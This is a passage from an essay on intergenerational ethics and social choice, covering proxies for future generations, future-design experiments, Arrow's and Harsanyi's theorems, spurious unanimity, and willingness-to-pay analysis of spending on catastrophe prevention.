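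Another reply is that future people have claims on us whatever we think of them. Rawls wrote that there is "nothing sacrosanct about the public decision" on how much to save, and that the absence of the injured parties makes the decision more open to question. He did not think this made him less of a democrat. Someone can believe that a majority has wronged its descendants, and even resort to civil disobedience, without wanting to replace democracy. Marglin's axiom concerns whose preferences a government reflects, and a government can reflect its electorate perfectly and still treat people outside it unjustly, as some did before women had the vote.

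It is harder to say what these claims are. The dams would change who meets whom, which raises Parfit's problem that the people who later live with a policy may owe their existence to it. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, whom Robinson quotes, adds that our environmental decisions shape what future people will want. Children who grow up beside a freshwater lake may not miss the sea. Doorn's answer is to preserve resources that keep choices open. This is a sensible obligation because it requires less guesswork about future people's tastes, though it assumes they will value having choices.

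Marglin's axiom also doesn't show that a majority may do whatever it likes to outsiders. If a town votes unanimously to pipe its sewage into the next town's reservoir, the vote establishes what the town wants but doesn't give it permission to do so. Robinson similarly argues that the liberal argument for letting people make their own mistakes is irrelevant when the effects fall largely on later generations.

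This objection is strongest against imposing a harm and weaker against failing to prevent one. A country that buries leaking waste harms its descendants, while a country too poor to build a sea wall fails to protect them. Doorn suggests entitling living people to a minimum level of safety, but capping the risk that measures taken for their safety could pass on to later generations. A majority could choose freely below that cap, but someone would still have to decide where to set it.

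### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Marglin was right that anyone who overrides voters for the sake of the unborn needs a mandate, and the unborn can't give one. Baum's paper helps show what a mandate would have to cover. He writes about AI systems designed to follow society's ethical views, but any attempt to base policy on people's values involves the three decisions he identifies: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Whoever sets up the process has to make all three at the start, because any later reconsideration will reflect how the process was first set up.

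Marglin's axiom is a decision about who has standing. Baum argues that future generations will probably get little consideration unless they have standing from the outset. He is less worried about children, although about a quarter of the people alive are under 15, because their parents invest heavily in them. People alive today have no comparable tie to those who will be living in 2400.

Values are hard to measure even in adults who can answer questions. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the present against the future. The yearly discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes later benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates. Researchers can't survey future people or observe what they buy, so the remaining option is a proxy, a living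 person who tries to say what future people would say.

Giving the unborn standing then raises the question of how many votes they should get. Suppose proxies cast one vote for each of the 12.5 trillion future people in the earlier example about extinction. The eight billion people alive today would have less than a tenth of one per cent of the votes, and the proxies could outvote them on everything. If all future generations together had one vote in a parliament of 500, they would almost never change a result. We can't work out the right number between these extremes from facts about the unborn.

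People can also abuse standing to get the result they want. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that they could change the make-up of society through fertility policy or even genocide. When the unborn have standing, they can do something much easier and appoint a proxy who already shares their views.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

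Some countries have appointed official proxies for future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012. A 2015 Welsh law established a commissioner who reviews public bodies' work and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons. All three offices depended on present-day politicians, who could appoint the proxy and remove the office, as happened in Israel and Hungary.

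Researchers in Japan have tried giving ordinary people the job of representing later generations, an approach the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls "future design". *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises its first laboratory test, in which groups of three people had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. Only 28 per cent of groups without a representative of later generations chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent of groups with one.

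*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) reports a tougher test in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The study divided 396 people from a wide range of occupations into 132 groups of three. The groups played in lines of six, with each group representing a generation. The first group in a line could take either 1,200 or 900 points, worth real money. Taking the larger sum cut both options by 300 points for every later group in the line. Each group would get 900 points if all of them took the smaller sum, but the fifth group would get nothing if they all took the larger one.

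Some groups just discussed the choice. In others, a randomly chosen member acted as "minister of future" and spoke for later generations, with no extra pay for doing it well. About 30 per cent of groups made the sustainable choice, with or without a minister. Shahrier and colleagues think the participants explain the difference from Japan. About 60 per cent of the Japanese students were willing to share in a separate test, while roughly three-quarters of the people in the Dhaka experiments put themselves first.

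A third procedure worked much better. All three members first imagined that they belonged to the next group and discussed what they would ask the present group to do. They then returned to their own place in the line and chose, voting anonymously if their choice differed from the request. Of the 48 groups that did this, 81 per cent chose the sustainable option.

That is a big effect, but the groups also differed in other ways. The role-playing groups met in 2016 and the others in 2015, and only the role-playing groups had the anonymous vote. The vote is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), people played a similar game alone, and taking the next person's perspective first still made them more likely to choose sustainably. Participants in either experiment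 may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

In 2021, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 950 people in Taiwan online and randomly assigned about half of them to imagine travelling to 2050 in a time machine, describe what they found there, and come back as representatives of future generations. Everyone then compared each of four carbon taxes with having no carbon tax. Those who did the exercise were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose each tax. The effect was as large for the least popular tax, which offered no rebate and reduced national income, as for the three that promised economic gains. But the control group had no alternative writing task, so extra time spent thinking about the climate might account for part of the result. Participants also did not have to pay the taxes they chose, and Kuo and colleagues mention another study in which imagining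 future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

These experiments show that speaking for the future can change what people choose, but not that the speakers know what future people would want, because the researchers had already fixed the answer. In Dhaka, for example, more points were better for the next group. A proxy in the North Sea debate would have to guess whether people in 2300 would prefer a safe lake or a living sea, and two honest proxies could disagree. A proxy choosing between the two nuclear treaties would have to know whether to speak for people who might never exist. Whoever appoints the proxy has to decide that first, and that decision will largely determine which treaty the proxy supports.

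Voters who appoint a proxy can choose a different one next time. The unborn can't choose or replace theirs, so their proxy doesn't represent them the way a member of parliament represents a constituency. The proxy is more like a guardian whom a court appoints for a small child. The child did not choose the guardian, but most people would think a hearing fairer if somebody argued the child's side. Similarly, a commissioner who can demand documents and make ministers answer in public makes the procedure fairer, even when the advice is no better than another expert's. The commissioner's mandate comes from living citizens, through the law that created the post.

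A commissioner appointed to represent future generations has a more convincing mandate for some tasks than for others. Nearly any future population will want breathable air and clean water, so the commissioner can insist on those while assuming little about what future people value. But a commissioner who sets the discount rate, or decides how much weight to give people who may never exist, is giving a personal view on questions that divide philosophers, and appointment by a parliament does not make it the view of future generations.

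The role-playing exercise may be the better device because its claim is more modest. The people in Dhaka who imagined themselves as the next group were still deciding as themselves. In Baum's terms, the exercise gives standing to nobody new, but it is a different way of measuring what living citizens value once they have considered a decision from the next group's position. A government could use it for that purpose without treating the results as votes by people not yet born.

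## Why conflicting values are hard to combine

After a government has decided who counts as the public and found out what those people value, it still has to combine their conflicting values into one policy. Baum calls this step aggregation. Economists have proved several theorems about it, most of which show that a few conditions that each look reasonable cannot all hold at once.

### Three budgets and no winner

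Suppose a country made up of three equal-sized groups has to choose a yearly budget for preventing catastrophes. The options are a large budget, a small one or none.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | Large | Small | None |
| Moderates | Small | None | Large |
| All-or-nothing voters | None | Large | Small |

The all-or-nothing voters think a small budget would buy committees and reports but no real protection, so they would rather keep the money or spend enough to make a difference.

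In a vote between two options at a time, the large budget beats the small one, the small one beats having no budget, and having no budget beats the large one, each by two groups to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes has great power over the result. If the country first votes between the small budget and no budget, the small one wins and then loses to the large one. If it starts with large against small, it ends up with no budget, and if it starts with large against no budget, it ends up with the small one.

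In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
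- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so it makes no difference whether the planners prefer the large budget strongly or only slightly. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers something does not remove the impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

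### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi found a more encouraging result in 1955 by considering options with uncertain outcomes, on whose probabilities everyone agrees. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out his three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks the options by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks them by expected utility.
3. Society follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society. If some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

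It follows that society's ranking must fit the formula

W = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ

where W is the value of an option for society, uᵢ is person *i*'s utility and wᵢ is a positive weight.

Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, a second gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and a third gives them 5 each. A coin toss between the first two gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome. Society must then be indifferent too, so the value it assigns to the third outcome must be halfway between the values of the other two. Only a weighted sum of their utilities gives this result in every such case.

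Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose a pandemic programme would lower today's taxpayers' utility by 2 units and raise the next generation's by 3. With equal weights, the total is +1 and the government should fund the programme. If taxpayers count double, the total is −1 and the government should not. Both answers are consistent with Harsanyi's assumptions. Mongin and Pivato note that the "people" in the formula can also stand for successive generations, with the weights acting as discount factors. Stern and Nordhaus could therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about δ.

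Equal weights don't solve the problem either, because the units of a utility scale are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale. If an analyst doubles every number on the taxpayers' scale, their loss becomes 4 and equal weights reject the programme, though nothing about the taxpayers has changed. To know which version treats people equally, the analyst must know when a unit on one person's scale matters as much as a unit on another's. People's choices can't show this, since they reveal only how each person ranks her own prospects. One convention sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, but this counts the gap between them the same for someone who would die in the worst outcome as for someone who would only pay more tax.

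Harsanyi also had an argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, who would rank policies by average utility. This observer still has to make comparisons between people, such as whether it is worse to be a taxpayer, with the taxpayer's preferences, or her grandchild, with the grandchild's.

Sen and the economist John Weymark doubted that Harsanyi's utilities measure wellbeing at all. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) summarises their objection that these utilities are only ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes, while utilitarianism needs amounts of wellbeing. The utilities come from choices between gambles. If a woman prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her utility must rise more over the first $500 than over the second. But each $500 might do her the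 same good, and she might simply dislike risk. Two people who would suffer equally in a disaster could therefore get different utilities because one dislikes risk more.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that words such as "wellbeing" had no precise quantitative meaning that Harsanyi could have failed to capture, so he went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They hold that Sen's logic shows that the utilities might not measure wellbeing, but that a separate argument is needed to show that they don't. Greaves may well be right, but a government still couldn't use her defence to work out how much the next generation's utility should count.

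### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People who argue about catastrophic risks rarely agree on the probabilities, although Harsanyi assumed they would. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group could maximise expected utility if it derived its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the procedure for combining beliefs to respect unanimity, and they required that the group never choose an option if every member preferred another. They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for combining beliefs, in which the group adopts one member's probabilities, meets these conditions.

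Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, proved a related theorem in 1995. Suppose two people and society all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and society follows the Pareto principle. If the two people have different utilities but rank at least one pair of options the same way, they must have identical probabilities. So when people differ in both beliefs and values, as they nearly always do, society cannot both maximise expected utility and follow the Pareto principle.

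Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason using an example with two people and two possible states of the world. Society's expected utility has two terms, one for each state, but the weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities has four, one for each person in each state. The four terms reduce to two if the people share their probabilities or their utilities, or if one of them gets no weight.

In one example of this conflict, two equally large regions have to approve a scheme to cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The scheme will shift the rains either north (event X) or south (event Y), and each region is 90 per cent sure that the rains will shift towards it.

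| | If X happens | If Y happens | Its own probability of X | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | +1 | −2 | 90% | 0.7 |
| Region B | −2 | +1 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | | |

Each region calculates an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and approves. Under the Pareto principle, society must approve too. But total welfare falls by 1 whichever event occurs, so a government that weights the regions equally should reject the scheme, whatever probability it uses.

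Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term spurious unanimity for cases where people share a preference for conflicting reasons. He argues that a government can take its reasons only from its citizens' reasons. If those reasons conflict, the shared preference gives the government no reason to agree. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

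This weakens the idea that a risk is legitimate if everyone exposed to it consents. One reason to value consent is that people usually know their own interests, so their agreement is evidence that the risk is worth taking. In the example, agreement is not evidence of this, because region A gains on average only if the probability of X is above two-thirds, and region B only if it is below one-third. At least one region must be wrong about its own interests, and both are wrong if the probability is between one-third and two-thirds.

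Consent can also make a risk permissible, whether or not the risk is wise. Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns what they decide. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" for a similar reason. He thinks people's preferences bear on what should come about in a democracy and their good bears on the general good, but the Pareto principle links their preferences to the general good.

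Approval by referendum in both regions could therefore entitle the government to go ahead with a scheme that makes things worse. But permission is weaker when it rests on a mistake, as when a patient agrees to an operation after misreading the odds. Here the government knows that at least one region is mistaken, so it should tell each region what the other expects and why, then ask again. If both still approve, they have accepted the risk for themselves, but they can't do so for a third region downwind or for people not yet born.

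Mongin extends the objection to cases where nobody is uncertain. He imagines a bridge that will bring a poor country more convenience and destroy its traditional way of life. Cynics support it because they want the old ways gone, and sentimentalists because they want the convenience, though each group regrets the effect the other welcomes. Mongin thinks their agreement gives a government no reason to build the bridge. This is less convincing, because nobody has made a mistake and both groups will still be glad of the bridge once it is built. Legislators often pass a law for different reasons, and it is hard to see why that alone should count against the law.

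### Fair chances and fair results

A government may have reason to distrust a unanimous preference even when everyone agrees on the odds. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a climate change that will help either the high latitudes or the low ones and hurt the other, though nobody knows which. Suppose that everyone's wellbeing is 5 without the change, and that the two scenarios are equally likely:

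| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High latitudes | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Low latitudes | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If a government judges fairness by people's prospects before the event (*ex ante*), the climate change seems harmless, because everyone still expects a wellbeing of 5. A government that judges fairness by final outcomes (*ex post*) will find that in either scenario half the world has nine times as much wellbeing as the other half. Anyone who cares about equality will think that is worse than 5 for everyone.

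Fleurbaey favors judging by final outcomes here. He asks the reader to imagine an adviser who shares the government's values and knows which scenario will occur. The adviser would recommend preventing the change in both scenarios, so the government can follow that advice without knowing which one will occur.

He also wants to avoid a common fault in rules that judge final outcomes. One such rule adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing in each scenario and calculates the expected total, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose one option is a gamble with an even chance that everyone has a wellbeing of 9 or everyone has 1, and the other gives everyone 4.5 for certain. Everyone prefers the gamble because their expected wellbeing is 5. But the rule ranks the certain option higher, because the average square root is about 2.1 for that option and 2 for the gamble. The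 rule overrides everyone's preference for the sake of equality, even though neither option would create any inequality.

Fleurbaey's solution is to calculate each scenario's equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The government then takes the expected value of these levels. If distributions are compared by the average square root of wellbeing, half the world at 9 and half at 1 is equivalent to everyone at 4, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. The climate change therefore lowers the equivalent from 5 to 4. The shared gamble has equivalents of 9 and 1, which average 5, so the rule allows it.

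However, the rule sometimes overrides people's preferences about their own prospects. If preventing the climate change would leave everyone at 4.5, both halves of the world would rather take the risk, because they expect 5. Fleurbaey's rule would still prevent it, because 4 is less than 4.5. In his favour, people agree only because they don't know which scenario is coming, and they would stop agreeing once they found out. The case for overriding them is weaker if the winners can compensate the losers afterwards, because everyone might then end up with 5.

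The economist Peter Diamond raises another objection, which resembles Broome's reply to Keeney. Under a rule based only on final outcomes, tossing a coin between Ann and Bob for a single dose of vaccine is as good as giving the dose to Ann, although the toss gives Bob a fair chance. Fleurbaey answers that if a fair chance matters to Bob, his wellbeing score should include it. This defends the rule, but the analyst must still decide how much a fair chance is worth.

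The rule scores the shared gamble at 5 and the climate change at 4, although everyone's expected wellbeing is the same. Surprisingly, it therefore rates a danger that will strike everyone or no one as better than a danger certain to strike half the world. Keeney's result about sharing risk has a similar implication. Fleurbaey suspects that the wish to avoid catastrophes whatever the sacrifice is attractive only because a catastrophe may endanger later generations. His model counts everyone relevant, including future people, but it assumes a fixed population, so we can't use it to compare extinction with a disaster that leaves survivors.

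The choice between prospects and results also affects budgets. According to Mongin and Pivato, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico observe that governments that judge policies by results typically spend more on dangers such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm the few people they strike.

### Values without an exchange rate

Arrow and Harsanyi assumed that each person can rank any two options. Some philosophers doubt this because they think certain values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. The North Sea dams would protect cities but turn a living sea into a lake. An economist can ask people what they would pay for safety and for the sea, but there may be no correct rate at which to exchange one for the other.

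Joseph Raz, among others, has made the best argument that conflicting values are hard to combine. Suppose a minister compares building the dams with moving people inland and keeping the sea, and after careful thought finds neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, making the dams €1 million cheaper would make them the better option. But most people who find the choice hard would still find it hard after that saving. So the options do not seem equal, though neither is better. Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". A formula with a fixed weight for marine life cannot represent this, since under any fixed weight there is a price for the dams at which a one-euro change decides which option is better.

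The rate might instead exist without the minister knowing it. Further study should then bring her closer to it, as it would for some questions, such as how many fish would die. Broome has suggested that the problem is vagueness. No exact sum separates the prices at which the dams are better from those at which the sea is, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't. On his view and on Raz's, an analyst could defend a range of rates but no single one.

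Governments have to make these trade-offs every week, and each choice implies a rate of exchange between the values. A government that refuses to spend €10 billion to save a fishery has in effect valued it at less than that. But the choice doesn't show that the implied rate is correct, and the same government may imply a very different rate when it decides about a forest.

One person weighing several values can face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research that applies Arrow's theorem to criteria instead of voters. If three policies rank differently on lives, nature and cost, an official who prefers whichever policy wins on most criteria can end up preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The mathematician Kenneth May used this in 1954 to explain why people's preferences in experiments were often cyclical.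 Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because a value's ranking is fixed while a voter's can change, so a rule for combining values doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings. Even without the theorem, the official still needs some way to weigh lives against nature.

### Ways out and what they cost

A government can escape each theorem by dropping one of its conditions. The mildest change to Arrow's conditions is to drop unrestricted domain, the requirement that a voting rule work for every possible set of preferences. If the all-or-nothing voters preferred a small budget to a large one, the small budget would beat both others. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of voters never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. There is some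 evidence that deliberation moves people towards such preferences. But a government can't count on that, and voters may disagree about which risks to reduce and who should pay, as well as how much to spend.

Dropping independence allows voting methods such as the Borda count, in which each option gets points for its place in each voter's ranking. In the budget example, all three options tie. Voters can also help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last.

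Grading the options can work better than ranking them. Suppose the planners grade the small budget "good", the moderates grade it "excellent" and the all-or-nothing voters grade it "poor". Its middle grade is "good". If the other two budgets each get one "excellent", one "acceptable" and one "terrible", their middle grade is "acceptable" and the small budget wins. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone, and if voters use very different standards, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Grading therefore depends on a comparison between people, much as Harsanyi's weights do.

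When people disagree about facts, the Pareto principle is the condition to weaken. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to choices for which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society can then use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. This fits the division of labour in which experts supply probabilities and the public supplies weights. The drawback is that the government will sometimes refuse what everyone wants, as it would with the scheme to cool the planet.

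Averaging beliefs can also waste evidence. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a new virus came from one of three sources, with initial probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. One laboratory rules out the third source and is now 96 per cent sure of the first. Another rules out the first and is now 96 per cent sure of the third. Together, their findings prove that the virus came from the second source, but the average of their beliefs gives that source a probability of only 4 per cent.

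*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proposes combining values linearly but beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. If either laboratory gives a source zero probability, the group then rules it out, which leaves the right answer. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only such rules let a group both maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each person's beliefs and values.

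A government could also accept an incomplete ranking and act only on comparisons that hold for every reasonable set of weights. The pandemic programme, which takes 2 from taxpayers and gives 3 to the next generation, is worth funding if a taxpayer's weight is less than 1.5 times that of someone in the next generation. If reasonable people put this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the government can fund the programme without choosing among their views. If they put it between 1 and 2, the ranking doesn't settle whether to fund the programme, and whoever controls the default decides.

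Incomplete rankings can also cause problems over time. A government that finds the dams and the sea incomparable could give up a cheap plan for the dams in order to keep the sea, and later give up the sea for a more expensive plan for the same dams. Neither step looks wrong alone, but the government ends up paying more for the same dams. The government can prevent this by letting earlier choices limit later ones. Incomplete rankings also don't solve the problem of disagreement about facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and proves that a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes even if everyone has the same set.

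The last option is to vote on the rule. In the budget example, each order of voting leads to a different budget. If the three groups can foresee this, each will want the order that leads to its favorite budget: large for the planners, small for the moderates, and none for the all-or-nothing voters. Their preferences over the three orders then form the same cycle as their preferences over the budgets. The same could happen in a vote among more elaborate rules, including those based on bargaining or voting among moral views.

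A vote on rules works better if people hold it before they know which rule will favour them, as the drafters of a constitution sometimes do. But they then have to accept results they may hate, and their descendants inherit a rule they never chose. Somebody also has to decide how to count that first vote. Most countries use the constitution they already have, which settles the question in practice but doesn't show that its way of counting was the right one.

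## Willingness to pay as the measure of public values

A government that needs a single scale for its citizens' conflicting values could use money. The amount a person would pay for safety reflects how she weighs it against everything else she could buy, and an analyst can add up these amounts across citizens. Shulman and Thornley want governments to set their spending on preventing catastrophes this way, funding every precaution that passes a cost-benefit test and no others. The benefits would include what citizens would pay for moral reasons. They prefer this to a strong longtermist policy because they expect voters to accept it.

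### How much risk the money has to remove

Their main example is the $400 billion package of precautions. On their cautious figures, cutting the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year. The benefit rises in proportion to the cut in risk, so the package breaks even at

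0.1 × 400 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.062 percentage points

That is about a thirtieth of the 1.85 per cent total risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. If the analyst counts only Americans who were already alive in 2025, the benefit falls to $517 billion and the break-even point rises to 0.077 points. Both break-even points are below the 0.1-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley regard as a low estimate. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 points. At $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, that cut is worth about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

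The whole package can pass the test even if part of it isn't worth buying. Suppose half the money would achieve four-fifths of the risk reduction. At 0.1 points, the first $200 billion would then buy $517 billion in benefits, and the second $200 billion only $129 billion. A government that followed the test strictly would fund only the first half. At 0.5 points the second half passes easily, so the case for spending the full $400 billion depends more on the best guess than it appears from the headline calculation.

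### Lives or years of life

Health economists often ask what a treatment costs per year of healthy life it adds. Shulman and Thornley try this metric in a footnote. A catastrophe that killed every American in 2033 would destroy about 14.6 billion years of life, so at $100,000 a year the package is worth

0.001 × 5/9 × 14.6 billion × $100,000 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $412 billion

American researchers frequently use $50,000 a year instead, which halves the benefit:

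| Metric | Benefit | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| $100,000 per healthy life-year | $412 billion | 0.097 points |
| $50,000 per healthy life-year | $206 billion | 0.194 points |

The package barely passes at $100,000 and clearly fails at $50,000. It would still fail at $50,000 if it cost $320 billion, Shulman and Thornley's figure before rounding up.

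They reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular moral significance and hasn't been updated since it became popular in the mid-1990s. Inflation and growth alone would take it above $100,000. This is a good reason to drop $50,000, but it doesn't justify replacing $100,000 with $7 million a life, or roughly $158,000 per year of life. The figures come from different official and medical conventions, so an analyst can reverse the verdict on the base case by switching between them, even if the public's values haven't changed.

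### Paying for moral reasons

The test described so far counts only what Americans would pay for their own safety. It would justify little or no spending on refuges, because they would save very few of the people now alive. Refuges are large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund them from altruistic willingness to pay, which is what citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges.

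The idea comes from *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Eric Posner and Sunstein 2017). (Richard Posner, who assigned a monetary value to extinction, is a different person.) The paper uses the example of Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from fishing nets. When dolphins die in the nets, their loss matters whether or not any human cares about it, but Sam also suffers because he does care. His distress is a loss of human welfare, so there is no good reason to leave it out of a method meant to promote welfare, and the amount he would pay to prevent it is the best available measure of its size.

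American regulators have occasionally counted what people would pay to benefit others. For a rule against prison rape, the Justice Department used a survey that found people outside prison would pay over $300,000 to prevent one case. For a rule on wheelchair access, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay even pennies each.

A common objection to counting altruistic willingness to pay is that concern for other people's costs cancels out concern for their benefits. If I care about my neighbour's safety, I should also care about the tax she pays for it, and an analyst who counts only the first concern will recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley accept this for benefits to fellow taxpayers, but future generations won't pay for the refuges we build, so they bear no cost to subtract from the benefit.

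A harder problem is that Posner and Sunstein's argument may not cover refuges. They would leave out a man who would pay to save dolphins on principle but feels nothing when they die, because he loses no welfare. Many people who would give $5 for a refuge could be like him. Shulman and Thornley note that on one theory, welfare consists in getting what you prefer, so a frustrated commitment counts as a loss even if you never feel it. But a government that adopts this theory has to deal with people's preferences about each other, and some people would pay to ban same-sex marriage or stamp out a religion. Posner and Sunstein let regulators exclude commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes. Adler and Posner, in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, also find it implausible that a government should satisfy unrestricted preferences, and they defend cost-benefit analysis only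 with suitable constraints. These constraints are sensible, but they are value judgements that don't come from anyone's willingness to pay.

The two proposals also use willingness to pay differently. For Posner and Sunstein, Sam's $1,000 measures only Sam's loss. Killing dolphins needlessly would be just as wrong if everyone like Sam disappeared. Shulman and Thornley set the whole public budget for refuges by altruistic willingness to pay, so if Americans stopped caring about the far future, the budget would be zero, however many future lives were at stake. They could fairly answer that they are describing what a democratic government may spend, not what refuges are worth. But their proposal would then be partly a theory of political authority and would need to be defended as one.

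### Why longtermists would accept the limit

Shulman and Thornley encourage longtermists to argue for their views in public and so raise the amount citizens are willing to pay. They are hopeful about this, partly because surveys suggest that people consider extinction worse once they think about the long run. But they ask longtermists to commit to never pressing a government to spend more than that amount, even in private, and even after it has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test.

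They think longtermists would give up little by making the commitment, because many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save present lives cheaply. The extra measures that only a longtermist would fund have diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's long-term potential. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second to be adopted would remove only a quarter of a point. Measures that fail the cost-benefit test would come after those that pass, when less risk is left to remove.

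Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. A government guided by willingness to pay would therefore still have somewhat different priorities from a strong longtermist, spending relatively more on preventing nuclear war and relatively less on AI and pandemics.

In return, longtermists would gain trust. If the public suspects that they would use government to impose heavy burdens for the sake of the far future, it may shut them out, leaving nobody to do the unrewarding work of campaigning for protection that benefits everyone. Shulman and Thornley compare this to a case of Parfit's in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he believes the traveller will pay him after they reach town. The traveller does better if he is someone who keeps such promises. A settled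 rule would also stop rival groups from wasting money lobbying against each other.

Even a small remaining risk matters greatly to a strong longtermist. If extinction would prevent 12.5 trillion lives, as in the earlier example, then leaving a hundredth of a percentage point of risk in place means 1.25 billion fewer lives in expectation. Someone who believes this has a strong motive to break the bargain when she can, and her opponents know it. Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the rule into executive orders, regulatory statutes and law. An executive order would protect the bargain only weakly, as the reversal of the discount-rate guidance in 2025 showed, so a statute would be better. The bargain makes most sense for longtermists who think the realistic alternative is today's level of spending, and they are probably right about that.

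### Rich and poor

The distributional objection to willingness to pay is that rich people will pay more than poor people for the same benefit, because each dollar matters less to them. If analysts simply add up the dollars, the preferences of the rich carry more weight.

Posner and Sunstein reply that a poor woman who spends her money on school supplies instead of a safer car is making a reasonable choice, and that regulators don't help her by forcing her to buy more safety than she wants. They add that American agencies use a single value per life for rich and poor, so official analyses don't rank people by income. The first reply works for cars but less well for nuclear war, where everybody gets the same protection and someone has to choose the level, and the second doesn't settle who should pay.

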